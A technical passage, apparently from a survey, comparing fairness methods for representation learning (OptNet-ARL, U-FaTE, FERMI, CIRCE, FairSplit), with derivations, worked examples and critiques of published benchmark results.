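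The gradient is simple too. Since the weights a are already the best ones, a small change in them has no first-order effect on the loss. When an encoder parameter θ changes, J_S therefore changes at the rate

−(2/n) · (s − Ka)ᵀ (∂K/∂θ) a,

which multiplies the adversary's errors, the change in the similarities and the adversary's weights. An encoder would get the same gradient from an ordinary adversary of this kind that someone had trained to completion and then frozen.

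This removes the cycling. In the xy game, men have the vector x and women −x. Suppose a linear ridge adversary predicts gender, coded as 1 or −1, with a penalty of γy² on its weight y. Its best weight is y = x/(x² + γ), which explains a share x²/(x² + γ) of the variance in gender. That share always falls as x moves towards zero, so the encoder can reduce it by moving directly towards the solution. But the slope of the share can vary greatly with x. With γ = 0.0001, it is 0.0002 at x = 1 and 50 at x = 0.01, so a step size large enough to make progress at the start would badly overshoot near the solution. Groups whose vectors overlap give milder slopes.

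OptNet-ARL's loss is closely related to HSIC. With a linear kernel on S, HSIC weights the part of s along each eigenvector of K by the eigenvalue κ. The ridge adversary weights it by κ²/(κ² + nγ), which is close to 1 unless κ is small. This makes the loss less sensitive to scale, but an encoder can still lower it by shrinking Z. In the age example with a hundred people at each age, Gaussian bandwidth 1 and γ = 0.0001, the regression on Z = A explains more than 99.9% of the variance of B = A². The regression on Z = 0.1A explains only 0.08% of the variance of B, but still explains 99% of the variance of A. A company whose target was A could therefore appear to have hidden B by shrinking its vectors tenfold, with almost no loss of measured usefulness.

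Sadeghi and colleagues normalise each vector to length 1, which limits such shrinking. In one dimension this would leave only each vector's sign, so they presumably normalised differently there.

As with other squared-error adversaries, this enforces only mean independence when S is a number such as exact age.

#### What minibatches do to the formula

The formula takes time proportional to n³, so Sadeghi and colleagues apply it to each minibatch separately. Each minibatch then gets its own adversary, which can fit chance patterns. With their bandwidth of 1 and γ = 0.0001, a regression on 128 people would explain about 5% of the variance in gender even if Z were a single standard normal number independent of gender. This share shrinks as the vectors become more alike, so the gradient is biased towards collapse, as it is with the usual HSIC estimate.

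They describe the procedure as simple stochastic gradient descent and say it is guaranteed to be stable if the encoder is sufficiently smooth. Strictly, that guarantee requires gradients that are correct on average, and these are biased unless each step uses all the data. The bias may not matter much in practice. On synthetic data with 4,000 training points, their results hardly changed with minibatch size above 25.

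They also prove that no encoder trained against an approximate adversary can beat theirs on both usefulness and fairness. But the theorem assumes that their encoder is the global optimum of its loss, which gradient descent may not find. Their own comparison of methods lists OptNet-ARL's solutions as local optima.

#### Results of OptNet-ARL

Sadeghi and colleagues compared OptNet-ARL with neural adversaries trained by plain gradient descent-ascent and by an extra-gradient method. They ran each method five times and fitted new classifiers to the frozen representations. The table gives median accuracies and standard deviations, in percent.

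| Method | Adult: income | Adult: gender | German: credit | German: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 76.5 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 5.7 |
| Extra-gradient | 83.7 ± 0.3 | 67.0 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 1.7 | 86.8 ± 4.1 |
| OptNet-ARL | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 67.4 ± 0.0 | 76.7 ± 2.2 | 80.1 ± 1.5 |

On the German dataset, a classifier could predict age from the adversarially trained vectors about as well as from the raw data, but from OptNet-ARL's vectors it did no better than guessing (81%). On Adult, the methods perform about equally well. Sadeghi and colleagues put the correlation between income and gender on Adult at 0.03 and conclude that an encoder can remove gender with almost no loss of accuracy. But the base rates that Zhao and Gordon report for the same dataset imply a correlation of about 0.2, so I expect parity to reduce accuracy.

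Sadeghi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 image network on CelebA to predict high cheekbones while hiding whether the person was smiling, two labels with a correlation of 0.45. OptNet-ARL trained faster than the adversarial methods and gave a better trade-off curve that varied much less between runs. However, the adversarial encoders had 128 dimensions, and OptNet-ARL became more stable when its representation was reduced from 128 dimensions to one, so part of its advantage may come from the lower dimension. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, the adversarial methods covered a large part of the trade-off curve, but in the full paper plain gradient descent-ascent covered only a small part. Both versions report large differences between runs.

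When the task was to predict smiling and hide gender, which are almost unrelated in CelebA, every method hid gender without losing accuracy. A better solver for the adversary seems to help most when the two goals conflict.

### Solving for the encoder's last layer

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, use a formula for part of the encoder instead. Their method, U-FaTE, splits the encoder into a neural feature extractor and a kernel encoder on top of it. Each iteration has two steps:

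1. Freeze the extractor, compute its features and solve the eigenvalue problem of K-T_Opt for the kernel encoder.
2. Freeze the kernel encoder and take a stochastic gradient step on the extractor, using the same objective.

The features therefore adapt to the fairness goal. U-FaTE also extends the eigenvalue solution to equalized odds by computing Dep(Z, S) within each value of Y and adding the results. For equality of opportunity, it uses only the people with Y = 1. The objective remains quadratic in the kernel encoder, so the eigenvalue solution still works, provided Y is not continuous.

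Both steps maximise the same objective, so training lacks the opposing goals that can cause cycling, but this alone doesn't prove convergence. As described, the algorithm enforces the constraint that Z has variance 1 only in the first step. A gradient step on the extractor can therefore raise the objective by increasing Z's variance, and the next eigenvalue solution then rescales Z and removes the gain. Dehdashtian and colleagues normalise the extractor's output for stability, but they state that U-FaTE has no guarantee of convergence or optimality. They prove only that the kernel encoder is optimal for the current features.

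They also write that OptNet-ARL measures only mean dependence, while Dep measures every kind. For gender the reverse is true, because Dep compares only the average Z of men and women. A neural extractor can exploit this more than a fixed set of features can, because it can learn features that give both groups the same average Z but different spreads.

*FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) trains two encoders alternately, solving an eigenvalue problem to find the best choice for one while the other is fixed. It builds on CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the description with the most similar vector. FairerCLIP leaves CLIP frozen and learns one kernel encoder for its image vectors and one for its text vectors. The objective rewards each encoder for dependence on Y, penalises it for dependence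 on S, and adds τ times the dependence between the two outputs so that images still match their descriptions.

If the labels are known, the objective can't fall, because each encoder's solution is the best available given the other's current one. But the resulting pair may still be poor. Suppose the image and text vectors each have two uncorrelated features of variance 1. The first image feature and the first text feature each add 0.5 to the objective through their dependence on Y, but they are unrelated to each other. The second features are unrelated to Y but match each other perfectly, which adds τ = 0.8. If both encoders start with the second features, neither will switch, because switching one alone would lower the objective from 0.8 to 0.5. If both used the first features, the objective would be 1.

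When labels are missing, FairerCLIP starts from CLIP's own predictions of Y and S. It updates the predictions of Y after each round but keeps those of S, since the new representations contain less and less information about S. The objective then changes between rounds and may no longer rise steadily. Dehdashtian and colleagues report training 4 to 10 times faster than existing methods. But FairerCLIP doesn't train a neural network, so it lacks the flexibility that was the reason for using gradients.

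### A measure with a simple inner maximum

A different way to get a guarantee is to choose a dependence measure whose adversary is easy to find. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, use maximal correlation, which they call Rényi correlation, between a model's decision Ŷ and S. If both are discrete, it is the second largest singular value of the table with entries

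P(Ŷ = i, S = j) / √(P(Ŷ = i) · P(S = j)).

The largest singular value is always 1. If S has two values, the squared correlation is the share of the variance of S that the decision explains. Let Fᵢ(X) be the probability that the model gives applicant X decision i, and code S as 1 or −1. Up to constants, training then solves

min over the model, max over w of E[loss + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(X) · (S·wᵢ − wᵢ²)].

The adversary has one number, wᵢ, for each decision i, and the best wᵢ is half the average of S among the people who receive that decision.

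The algorithm computes these averages over the whole training set before every step on the model. The number of steps it needs to reach a point where the gradient has length at most ε is proportional to 1/ε², the same rate as for training without fairness. The proof assumes a smooth loss and requires every decision to keep some minimum probability. For a discrete S with more than two values, the rate is 1/ε⁴, and the result uses a weaker sense of stationarity that allows for kinks, which can occur because the best adversary may jump when two singular values cross.

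For the model, the theorems of Baharlouei and colleagues guarantee only a stationary point. They write that the task can be "efficiently solved to optimality" when S is discrete, but this describes only what they can guarantee for the inner problem.

On the Adult, Bank and German datasets, logistic regression lost less accuracy with this penalty than with HSIC or ordinary correlation, and it reached levels of fairness that it often couldn't reach with those penalties. The paper's explanation is non-linear dependence. But when the decision and the attribute are both binary, zero correlation implies independence, so this explanation works only if the other penalties were applied to the model's scores.

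### Why FERMI's minibatch gradients are unbiased

A pass through all the data before each step is impractical for a large network. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, remove the need for it with an algorithm called FERMI. They measure dependence by the exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI),

ERMI = Σⱼ Σᵣ P(Ŷ = j, S = r)² / (P(Ŷ = j) · P(S = r)) − 1.

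ERMI is the sum of the squared singular values, excluding the first, of the table above. It equals the classical mean square contingency, as does the normalised kernel measure of Fukumizu and colleagues. If S or Ŷ has only two values, ERMI is the squared Rényi correlation.

For example, suppose men and women are equally common and the employer interviews 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The joint probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so ERMI is 0.26/0.25 − 1 = 0.04.

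Computing ERMI separately on each minibatch gives a gradient that is wrong on average, because the formula contains squares and ratios of averages. In the extreme case of a minibatch of one person, S has only one value, so ERMI and its gradient are zero whatever the model predicts.

Lowy and colleagues get round this with a version of the identity

a²/b = max over w of (2wa − w²b), for b > 0.

Taking a = P(Ŷ = j, S = r)/√P(S = r) and b = P(Ŷ = j) for every cell of the table gives

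ERMI = max over W of Σⱼ Σᵣ [2Wᵣⱼ · P(Ŷ = j, S = r)/√P(S = r) − Wᵣⱼ² · P(Ŷ = j)] − 1.

The probabilities that depend on the model now appear without squares or ratios, and each is an average over applicants. P(S = r) doesn't depend on the model, so the company computes it once. With W fixed, the gradient computed from a single random applicant is therefore an unbiased estimate of the full gradient.

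In the example, the best W has 0.85 for the pairs man–interview and woman–reject, and 0.57 for the other two. If the next minibatch is a single man, the slope of the penalty with respect to his interview probability is 0.8, so the step lowers that probability. For a single woman, the slope is −0.8, so the step raises hers. A minibatch of one person is enough to compute the slope because the table W stores information about the gap from earlier minibatches.

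Each iteration takes a descent step on the model and an ascent step on W, using the same minibatch. This is gradient descent-ascent, which circles forever or spirals outwards in the xy game. Adding a penalty on the adversary stops the spiral in that game, and the term −Wᵣⱼ² · P(Ŷ = j) is the corresponding penalty here. It makes the payoff strongly concave in W as long as P(Ŷ = j) stays above some μ > 0 for every decision j.

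### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem also assumes that the loss and the predicted probabilities are smooth functions of the model's parameters, with bounded slopes, and that every group occurs in the data. It requires W to stay within a ball, although the experiments were run without this constraint. The computation needed to reach an expected gradient of length at most ε depends on the setting.

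| Setting | Cost is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Any minibatch size | 1/ε⁵ gradient evaluations |
| Minibatch size proportional to 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations |
| All data at every step | 1/ε² iterations |
| No minimum probability μ | 1/ε⁸ gradient evaluations |

At the first rate, reaching a gradient ten times smaller can take 100,000 times as much computation, compared with 10,000 times for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. A larger λ or a smaller μ requires more iterations, and the two may well occur together. A model that rejects everyone satisfies parity, and as training with a heavy penalty approaches such a model, the probability of an interview approaches zero.

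A second theorem covers the population loss rather than the loss on the training sample. If there is enough data and the algorithm uses each record only once, it reaches an approximate stationary point at the same 1/ε⁵ rate.

Convergence to a stationary point does not guarantee that the point is a good solution. Lowy and colleagues write that FERMI can achieve any trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but add in a footnote that this is true only insofar as stationary points are approximate minimisers. The encoder that stopped at w = 4 in the earlier Gaussian-kernel example was also at a stationary point, so its training run would count as a success under a theorem of this kind, even though its parity gap could be nearly 100 points.

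### What FERMI protects

S must be discrete, so age can be recorded in ten bands but not as an exact value. The decision must also be discrete, and the protection covers only that decision.

An ERMI of zero also guarantees independence only for decisions drawn at random using the model's probabilities, not for decisions made by applying a threshold to them. Suppose the model gives half the men an interview probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and gives every woman 0.5. ERMI is zero because both groups average 0.5, but an employer that interviews everyone with a probability above 0.6 would interview half of the men and none of the women.

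In return, a small ERMI has a direct meaning for yes-or-no decisions:

parity gap = √(ERMI · Var(Ŷ) / Var(S)).

With two groups of equal size, the gap is at most √ERMI, so an ERMI of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.10. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel gives no such limit. Lowy and colleagues, and later *Dr. FERMI* (2023), describe ERMI itself as an upper bound on the violation of parity. The gap as defined here needs the square root, because in the interview example ERMI is 0.04 and the gap is 0.20.

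The method could extend to discrete representations, because the algebra doesn't require j to be a decision. An encoder that assigned each applicant to one of 64 codes could use ERMI to make the code independent of gender, and any model built on the code would then satisfy parity. The clustering algorithm of Baharlouei and colleagues comes close to this, assigning each person to one of K clusters and penalising assignments that reveal S. With 14 clusters on Adult and Bank, a strong penalty made the proportion of the two groups almost equal across clusters, but making the clusters completely fair sharply increased the clustering loss. A cluster number also gives an employer much less information than a vector of a few hundred numbers.

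### FERMI in experiments

In the clearest test of the theory, Lowy and colleagues trained logistic regression on Adult with minibatches of 1 to 64 people. They included a naive baseline that replaces some predictions at random with the majority label. With minibatches of one, none of the competing methods beat this baseline. FERMI did almost as well with minibatches of four as with the full dataset.

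A competing method by Mary and colleagues minimises the same population loss as FERMI but estimates it with a kernel approximation. Lowy and colleagues found that its stochastic version does not converge. FERMI did better even when both methods used all the data at every step, so unbiased minibatch gradients can't fully explain its advantage.

They also trained a neural network to detect toxic comments, using the religion mentioned in each comment as the sensitive attribute. FERMI and a kernel-based penalty called MinDiff performed about equally well with minibatches of 128, but FERMI had the better trade-off with minibatches of 16. In another test on Adult, they hid 90% of the gender labels at random, and FERMI's results were only slightly worse than with all the labels.

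The test with many attributes is harder to interpret. Lowy and colleagues combined up to 18 binary attributes in the Communities dataset, which makes 262,144 possible groups for roughly 2,000 communities. Almost all the groups are empty, and many of the others must have very few members, so the dependence measured in the training sample is a poor estimate of dependence in the population. FERMI still had the lowest test error for a given violation.

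Several later papers build on the same rewriting. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) uses it to train with added noise that protects individual records, and notes that one can't run stochastic gradient descent on the original formula because it lacks an unbiased gradient. *Dr. FERMI* guards against changes in the data distribution. *f-FERM* (2023) extends the min-max form to a family of measures called f-divergences, again with unbiased gradients and a convergent algorithm. The paper leaves open which f-divergence gives the best trade-off.

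For vectors and continuous attributes, neural networks can search for the two functions with the largest correlation. *Scalable Infomin Learning* (2023) calls this approach Neural Rényi and classes it as adversarial. In theory it has the advantages of Rényi correlation, but neural networks must again find the inner maximum, so the convergence theorems no longer apply.

### Fitting the difficult part before training

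Equalized odds is hard to enforce with minibatches when Y is continuous, because each minibatch has hardly any people with similar values of Y. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) moves the estimation that conditions on Y out of the training loop, using a measure called the conditional independence regression covariance (CIRCE).

Before training, the company sets aside some data and uses kernel ridge regression to predict the kernel features of S from Y. These features are the functions of S from which the kernel computes its similarities. For each person, let r be the difference between the actual and the predicted features. If the regression is perfect, r averages zero at every value of Y. For any functions g and h, it follows that

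E[g(Z) · h(Y) · r] = E[h(Y) · Cov(g(Z), features of S | Y)].

If the left side is zero for every h, the conditional covariance must be zero at every value of Y. If this also holds for every g, and the kernels are rich enough, Z is independent of S given Y. Pogodin and colleagues prove this equivalence for kernels that include the Gaussian, building on a 1980 result by J. J. Daudin. The regression involves only S and Y, which don't change during training, so one fit is enough.

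On a minibatch of m people, the penalty is

1/(m(m − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) · k(yᵢ, yⱼ) · ⟨rᵢ, rⱼ⟩.

CIRCE fixes two problems in Behnam and Wang's method. It detects dependence that changes sign with Y, because h(Y) can change sign too. It also does not falsely indicate dependence for a binary S with unequal base rates, because it only requires r to have mean zero given Y, not to be independent of Y.

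Pogodin and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value, and that the error from using a minibatch of size m shrinks as 1/√m. The error from the regression shrinks at best as 1/M^(1/4) in a smooth, Gaussian-kernel case, where M is the number of people set aside for it, so halving this error takes 16 times as much data. Unlike minibatch noise, a mistake in the regression is the same at every step and doesn't average out. If the regression underestimates the share of men among good performers, r no longer averages zero for them, and the penalty discourages Z from revealing Y even when equalized odds holds.

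They prove nothing about training, but the standard convergence theorem for stochastic gradient descent seems to apply. With the regression and the kernels fixed, every pair of different people gives an unbiased estimate of the measure. Pairing a person with themselves adds only a constant, because a Gaussian kernel gives k(zᵢ, zᵢ) = 1 for any encoder. The gradient is therefore unbiased, and a smooth neural encoder should approach a stationary point of the loss that uses the fitted regression. This requires neither a discrete S nor an adversary. A fixed kernel on Z still has its usual weaknesses, including that the encoder may lower the penalty by shrinking Z.

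The experiments compared CIRCE with two other penalties, HSCIC and GCM. HSCIC requires three regressions, two of them repeated on every minibatch. GCM uses the covariance between residuals of Z and S. On simple synthetic data, all three removed the unwanted dependence and reduced accuracy by about the same amount. When Y had 20 dimensions, HSCIC failed completely, and GCM reduced accuracy more than CIRCE did.

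In one image experiment, a network had to predict a shape's vertical position without relying on its horizontal position, which was a more precise clue during training but useless afterwards. When the clue depended on the square of the noise in S, GCM did poorly, for the same reason that A and A² have zero covariance in the age example. CIRCE did best over ten runs. On face photographs, where the network had to predict camera angle and ignore lighting, CIRCE's advantage over HSCIC was small. Pogodin and colleagues name fairness as an application, but none of these experiments involves a protected attribute or measures an equalized odds gap.

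## Whether the methods differ in practice, and whether optimisation is the reason

The claim that HSIC training falls short because it lacks a convergence guarantee rests on one set of experiments, which Sadeghi and colleagues published in 2022. They compared K-T_Opt, their exact eigenvector method, with neural encoders trained on HSIC, neural encoders trained against adversaries, and Spectral-ARL. K-T_Opt had the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but the HSIC encoders differed from it in much more than the optimiser.

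### The 2022 comparison

| Dataset | Size | Target | Sensitive attribute | Dimensions of Z for the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 18,000 points | 16 classes | Four continuous numbers | 15 |
| Folktables, Washington | 76,225 people | Employed or not | Age | 1 |
| Folktables, New York | 196,967 people | Employment, four categories | Age | 3 |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | High cheekbones | Gender and age, four groups | 1 |

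They tried 70 to 100 values of λ and trained the neural encoders with five random seeds. They measured usefulness by accuracy on the target. For unfairness, they used the same scores as when checking Dep, which were kernel canonical correlation on the synthetic data and variation in the predictions across groups on the other data.

In the synthetic problem, four hidden normal variables each determine one input, one coordinate of S and one yes-or-no part of the target. Every input contains information about S, so an encoder whose output is independent of S has to discard everything. A classifier can then only guess among 16 equally likely classes, with about 6% accuracy.

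K-T_Opt covered almost the whole trade-off curve on every dataset except New York, and its results were stable. The HSIC encoders did worse. The adversarial encoders varied a lot between runs on Folktables. On the synthetic data, neither they nor Spectral-ARL ever reached independence. The paper plots these curves without a table of values, so the differences are hard to quantify.

The choice of loss accounts for Spectral-ARL's results on both the synthetic data and CelebA. Its failure on the synthetic data can't be due to poor optimisation, because it also solves its problem exactly. Its squared-error adversary can't predict two coordinates of S from the matching inputs, so an encoder can keep those inputs without penalty. These inputs determine two of the four parts of the target, enough for an accuracy of about 25%. On CelebA, Spectral-ARL did as well as K-T_Opt because, according to Sadeghi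 and colleagues, a linear kernel works as well as a richer one when the attributes are categorical.

### What else differed from the HSIC encoders

Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the weaker HSIC results to the lack of a guarantee that training finds the best solution. But the methods also differed in other ways, any of which could have affected the curves. The HSIC encoders were neural networks, while K-T_Opt used weighted sums of random features. The HSIC encoders were trained to minimise a prediction loss plus full HSIC, while K-T_Opt traded off two values of Dep, the simplified measure. The HSIC training also had no constraint on the scale of Z and used gradients from minibatches.

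The fairness score on the census data and the photographs depends only on the predictions. Full HSIC also penalises group differences in the representation that don't affect the predictions. An encoder that minimised full HSIC perfectly could therefore lose accuracy to gain protection that the score doesn't measure.

Because the scale of Z is not constrained, an encoder can lower HSIC by shrinking Z without removing any sensitive information. A better optimiser might therefore have made the curve worse, which would reverse the explanation.

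Tuning may also have affected the results. For the adversarial encoders, Sadeghi and colleagues chose whichever of five learning rates gave the lowest target loss on validation data. This rule ignores the fairness term, so it may favour learning rates at which the encoder keeps more information about S. They don't describe a separate procedure for the HSIC encoders.

The methods also differed in their number of dimensions on the synthetic and New York data. K-T_Opt chose its number at each λ, while the other methods kept 15 or 3 throughout. When fixed at 15 dimensions, K-T_Opt also did worse on the synthetic data and never reached independence, even though its solver is exact.

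This doesn't prove that dimension limited the HSIC encoders' performance. K-T_Opt has to give every dimension a variance of about 1, so at large λ its output must vary in 15 dimensions, but a neural encoder can output a constant in the dimensions it doesn't need. Dimension also can't explain the results for Washington and CelebA, where every method used one dimension.

### An experiment that would isolate the optimiser

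A fair test would keep K-T_Opt's objective, features, constraint and number of dimensions, and change only the optimiser. The eigenvectors give the best possible value of the objective. One would compare this value with the final values from perhaps 50 gradient runs with random starts, some using all the data and others using minibatches.

The two-input example from the section on exact solutions shows what such a report might look like. At λ = 0.5, the best value of the objective is 0.2608. Suppose we start from w = (1, 0), which keeps only the input that covaries with S, and at each step add Mw to w and rescale the result to length 1. The objective rises from −0.14 to 0.242 after five steps and to 0.2607 after ten.

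The full-data result is fairly predictable because K-T_Opt's objective has no bad local optima for a fixed number of dimensions. The experiment would mainly measure the harm from minibatches and early stopping.

Nobody knows the best possible loss for neural encoders trained on HSIC, but one could still check whether training misses a better encoder by training a network to copy the outputs of K-T_Opt's encoder and then continuing to train it on the HSIC loss. If it ended with a clearly lower loss than networks of the same design trained from random starts, ordinary training must have missed a better encoder. If the losses were about equal but the fairness scores still differed, the loss function itself would be the more likely cause. The 2022 paper doesn't report such a test or give final losses for its neural encoders.

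### The trade-off curves from U-FaTE

The same three researchers repeated the comparison in 2024 (Dehdashtian et al.), using U-FaTE to estimate two limits. The data-space trade-off is the best any encoder can do with the inputs X. The label-space trade-off is the best possible if Z could depend directly on Y and S. The gap between them reflects information about Y that X lacks, which no optimiser can recover.

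The other methods were tested on CelebA and the Washington census data with the same targets and sensitive attributes as in 2022. K-T_Opt was again the most stable method and the closest to the data-space curve for demographic parity, but this time it didn't cover the whole range of fairness. The HSIC encoders and OptNet-ARL reached near-optimal accuracy in most cases but also didn't cover the whole range. Adversarial training covered it but varied the most between runs. How much of the curve a method covers evidently depends on the setup.

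They also used FairFace, a set of face photographs, with sex as the target and seven racial groups as the sensitive attribute. Enforcing fairness on this task reduces accuracy little or not at all. The gaps below are in percentage points, and they trained each method separately for the two criteria.

| Method | Accuracy, parity | Parity gap | Accuracy, equalized odds | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
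| Adversarial training | 92.5% | 6.1 | 91.6% | 3.0 |
| HSIC | 91.4% | 5.9 | 93.4% | 2.1 |
| OptNet-ARL | 93.3% | 5.8 | 93.4% | 2.3 |
| U-FaTE | 94.4% | 3.1 | 97.9% | 1.1 |

For parity, HSIC was slightly fairer than the adversary and slightly less accurate. For equalized odds, it was both fairer and more accurate. The table doesn't show how much the results varied across seeds, so the small differences may be noise.

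U-FaTE's lead is larger but uncertain. Dehdashtian and colleagues write that they estimated the trade-offs from all the available samples, with no separate test set, so some of the lead could come from overfitting. The sample counts they list are smaller than the full datasets, which makes the procedure unclear. U-FaTE also uses a different loss and last layer. Its results suggest that better encoders exist, but not that the HSIC networks stopped at a high value of their own loss.

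Better data sometimes helped more than any of these methods. Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the features of more than 900 pretrained image models. On FairFace, a few of these models beat U-FaTE's data-space curve for equalized odds with ordinary supervised pretraining, probably because they had learned from much larger datasets.

### HSIC and adversaries in a large benchmark

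None of this settles whether HSIC works better than an adversary. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in 45,079 experiments, using the same preprocessing for every method. Its HSIC penalty applies to the model's predictions instead of the representation. Of the two adversarial methods it tested, AdvDebias gives the adversary only the prediction, while LAFTR, the method of Madras and colleagues, gives it the representation Z.

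HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It did especially well on tabular data and less well on images. AdvDebias's results were scattered across the plots. Raising the fairness weight reliably made most other methods fairer, but not AdvDebias.

LAFTR, however, had the most stable fairness scores of all the methods during training, so not every adversarial method is unstable. LAFTR also has a reconstruction loss, and the benchmark doesn't show whether its greater stability came from that loss, the adversary's input or something else.

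The benchmark also gives reason to doubt some earlier comparisons. On the German credit data, an untreated model had a parity gap between age groups of 12.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0 over ten trials. Han and colleagues advise against using this dataset to assess fairness, but it is the tabular dataset on which OptNet-ARL had its clearest advantage over adversaries. Han and colleagues also found that earlier papers' published accuracies for Adult differed by as much as 17 points, so one can't safely compare numbers across papers.

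A baseline's name can be misleading. The HSIC baseline in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) uses linear kernels on both the prediction and the sensitive attributes, so it controls only linear dependence. The methods could rank differently if the baseline used a Gaussian kernel.

### Why the adversaries varied so much

AdvDebias can be unreliable, as results on Adult show. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports a parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 points for AdvDebias, compared with 2.1 ± 0.9 for its own kernel penalty and 1.3 ± 1.0 for a direct penalty on the gap. AdvDebias also had the lowest accuracy. Its average gap is close to the 16.7 points that Han and colleagues measured for an untreated model. But Shkabrii and colleagues, who tuned the adversary's weight, got a gap of 6.1 ± 5.7 on the same dataset, so the 16.3-point gap may partly reflect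 poor tuning.

The spread of results across seeds is better evidence of an optimisation problem than their average. In Shkabrii and colleagues' experiments on Adult, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.6 points for an untreated model, 0.5 for HSIC on predictions and 5.7 for the adversary. Each seed changes the data split as well as the starting weights, so the runs solve slightly different problems. Even so, we would expect the adversarial runs to agree more closely if each had reached the best solution. Alternatively, the optimum itself might jump when the data change slightly, as it can when λ is near a value where the best encoder switches from keeping an input to dropping it. Reporting the final losses would help to distinguish these explanations.

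Kernel methods can be unstable too. On CelebA, MMD-B-Fair, which is based on a kernel statistical test, had a parity gap of 37.1 ± 13.3 points, while the spread for the adversary was ± 3.4 points.

HSIC avoids the second network that an adversary requires, but this saved hardly any time. Compared with ordinary training, applying HSIC to the predictions took 5% longer on Adult and 3% longer on CelebA, while training with an adversary took 7% less time on Adult and 3% more on CelebA.

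### How FairSplit works

Shkabrii and colleagues also tested their own method, FairSplit, which uses a mask to assign each coordinate of the representation Z to either a Fair Space or a Sensitive Space. The classifier receives only the Fair Space. Training lowers the HSIC between the Fair Space and S and raises it between the Sensitive Space and S. This penalises information about S in the Fair Space and also gives the encoder somewhere else to put it.

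For each coordinate j, let V_Y be its variation within the target classes and V_S its variation within the sensitive groups. The mask value b minimises

b² · V_Y + (1 − b)² · V_S,

which gives b = V_S / (V_Y + V_S). FairSplit averages this value over many minibatches and keeps the coordinate in the Fair Space if the result exceeds 0.5.

Suppose differences between classes account for 30% of a coordinate's variance and differences between genders for 10%. Then V_Y is 0.7 and V_S is 0.9 of the total, so b = 0.56 and the coordinate stays. In effect, the rule keeps coordinates that separate the classes more than they separate the groups. The coordinate in this example still contains some information about gender, which the HSIC penalty has to remove.

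Each training step updates the network by gradient descent and then the mask by the formula. The HSIC penalty uses a Gaussian kernel on Z and the normalisation of Fukumizu and colleagues, which makes it harder for the encoder to lower the penalty by shrinking Z. The formula makes each mask update exact for the current network, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole procedure reaches a global optimum.

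### What the parity bound covers

The paper proves that, for a linear classifier with K outputs,

gap between the groups' average outputs ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC.

Here d is the number of coordinates in the Fair Space, B is the largest absolute weight in the classifier, and c depends on the sizes of the groups and is about 2.8 for two equal groups. With two outputs, 334 coordinates, B = 0.1 and an HSIC of 0.0001, the groups' average outputs can differ by at most 0.07.

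The proof uses HSIC with linear kernels, which is the sum of squared covariances between the coordinates of Z and the group indicators. A linear classifier takes weighted sums of the coordinates, so its outputs can covary with the groups only if the coordinates do. The size of its weights limits how much it can amplify those covariances, which is where B and √(K · d) come from.

The training penalty differs from the HSIC in the bound because it uses a Gaussian kernel and is normalised. A penalty of exactly zero means the Fair Space is independent of S, so the HSIC in the bound is also zero, but a small positive penalty doesn't by itself limit that HSIC. Shkabrii and colleagues can still compute the bound after training. It was 2.0 times the actual gap in average outputs on Adult and 2.4 times on CelebA, but 14.3 times on the criminal justice dataset COMPAS, where the smallest group was 5%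 of the data.

Even a bound of zero wouldn't guarantee equal decisions, because scores with the same average can still have a wider spread for one gender.

### FairSplit's results on CelebA and Adult

On CelebA, the target was the label "attractive" and the sensitive attribute was gender. Average precision (AP) measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. For each method, Shkabrii and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the untreated model's AP on validation data. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five seeds.

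| Method | CelebA: parity gap | CelebA: AP | Adult: parity gap | Adult: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 52.8 ± 0.8 | 84.5 ± 0.4 | 19.4 ± 0.6 | 76.7 ± 0.5 |
| Adversary on predictions | 45.9 ± 3.4 | 84.9 ± 0.7 | 6.1 ± 5.7 | 72.8 ± 2.6 |
| HSIC on the whole embedding | 26.6 ± 1.4 | 80.7 ± 0.7 | – | – |
| HSIC on predictions | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 81.3 ± 0.5 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| DiffMCDP | 20.4 ± 2.4 | 80.6 ± 1.0 | 3.0 ± 0.4 | 73.6 ± 0.2 |
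| FairSplit | 18.3 ± 1.1 | 80.4 ± 1.1 | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 72.9 ± 0.9 |

HSIC cut the CelebA gap by half or more, while the adversary reduced it by only seven points. But the adversary lost no AP, so the table compares the methods at different points on the trade-off between AP and the gap. The selection rule allowed the adversary to lose about four points of AP in return for a smaller gap, so either none of the stronger settings that Shkabrii and colleagues tried reduced the gap further, or those that did lost too much AP.

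FairSplit's lead over both HSIC versions on CelebA is large compared with the spread over seeds. Its lead over DiffMCDP, which directly penalises differences between the groups' score distributions, could be chance. On Adult, DRAlign had an even smaller gap than FairSplit, 0.7 ± 0.5, so FairSplit has no clear advantage there. FairSplit's 18-point gap on CelebA is still far from parity. The groups' base rates differ by 40 points, so closing the rest of the gap would require more errors.

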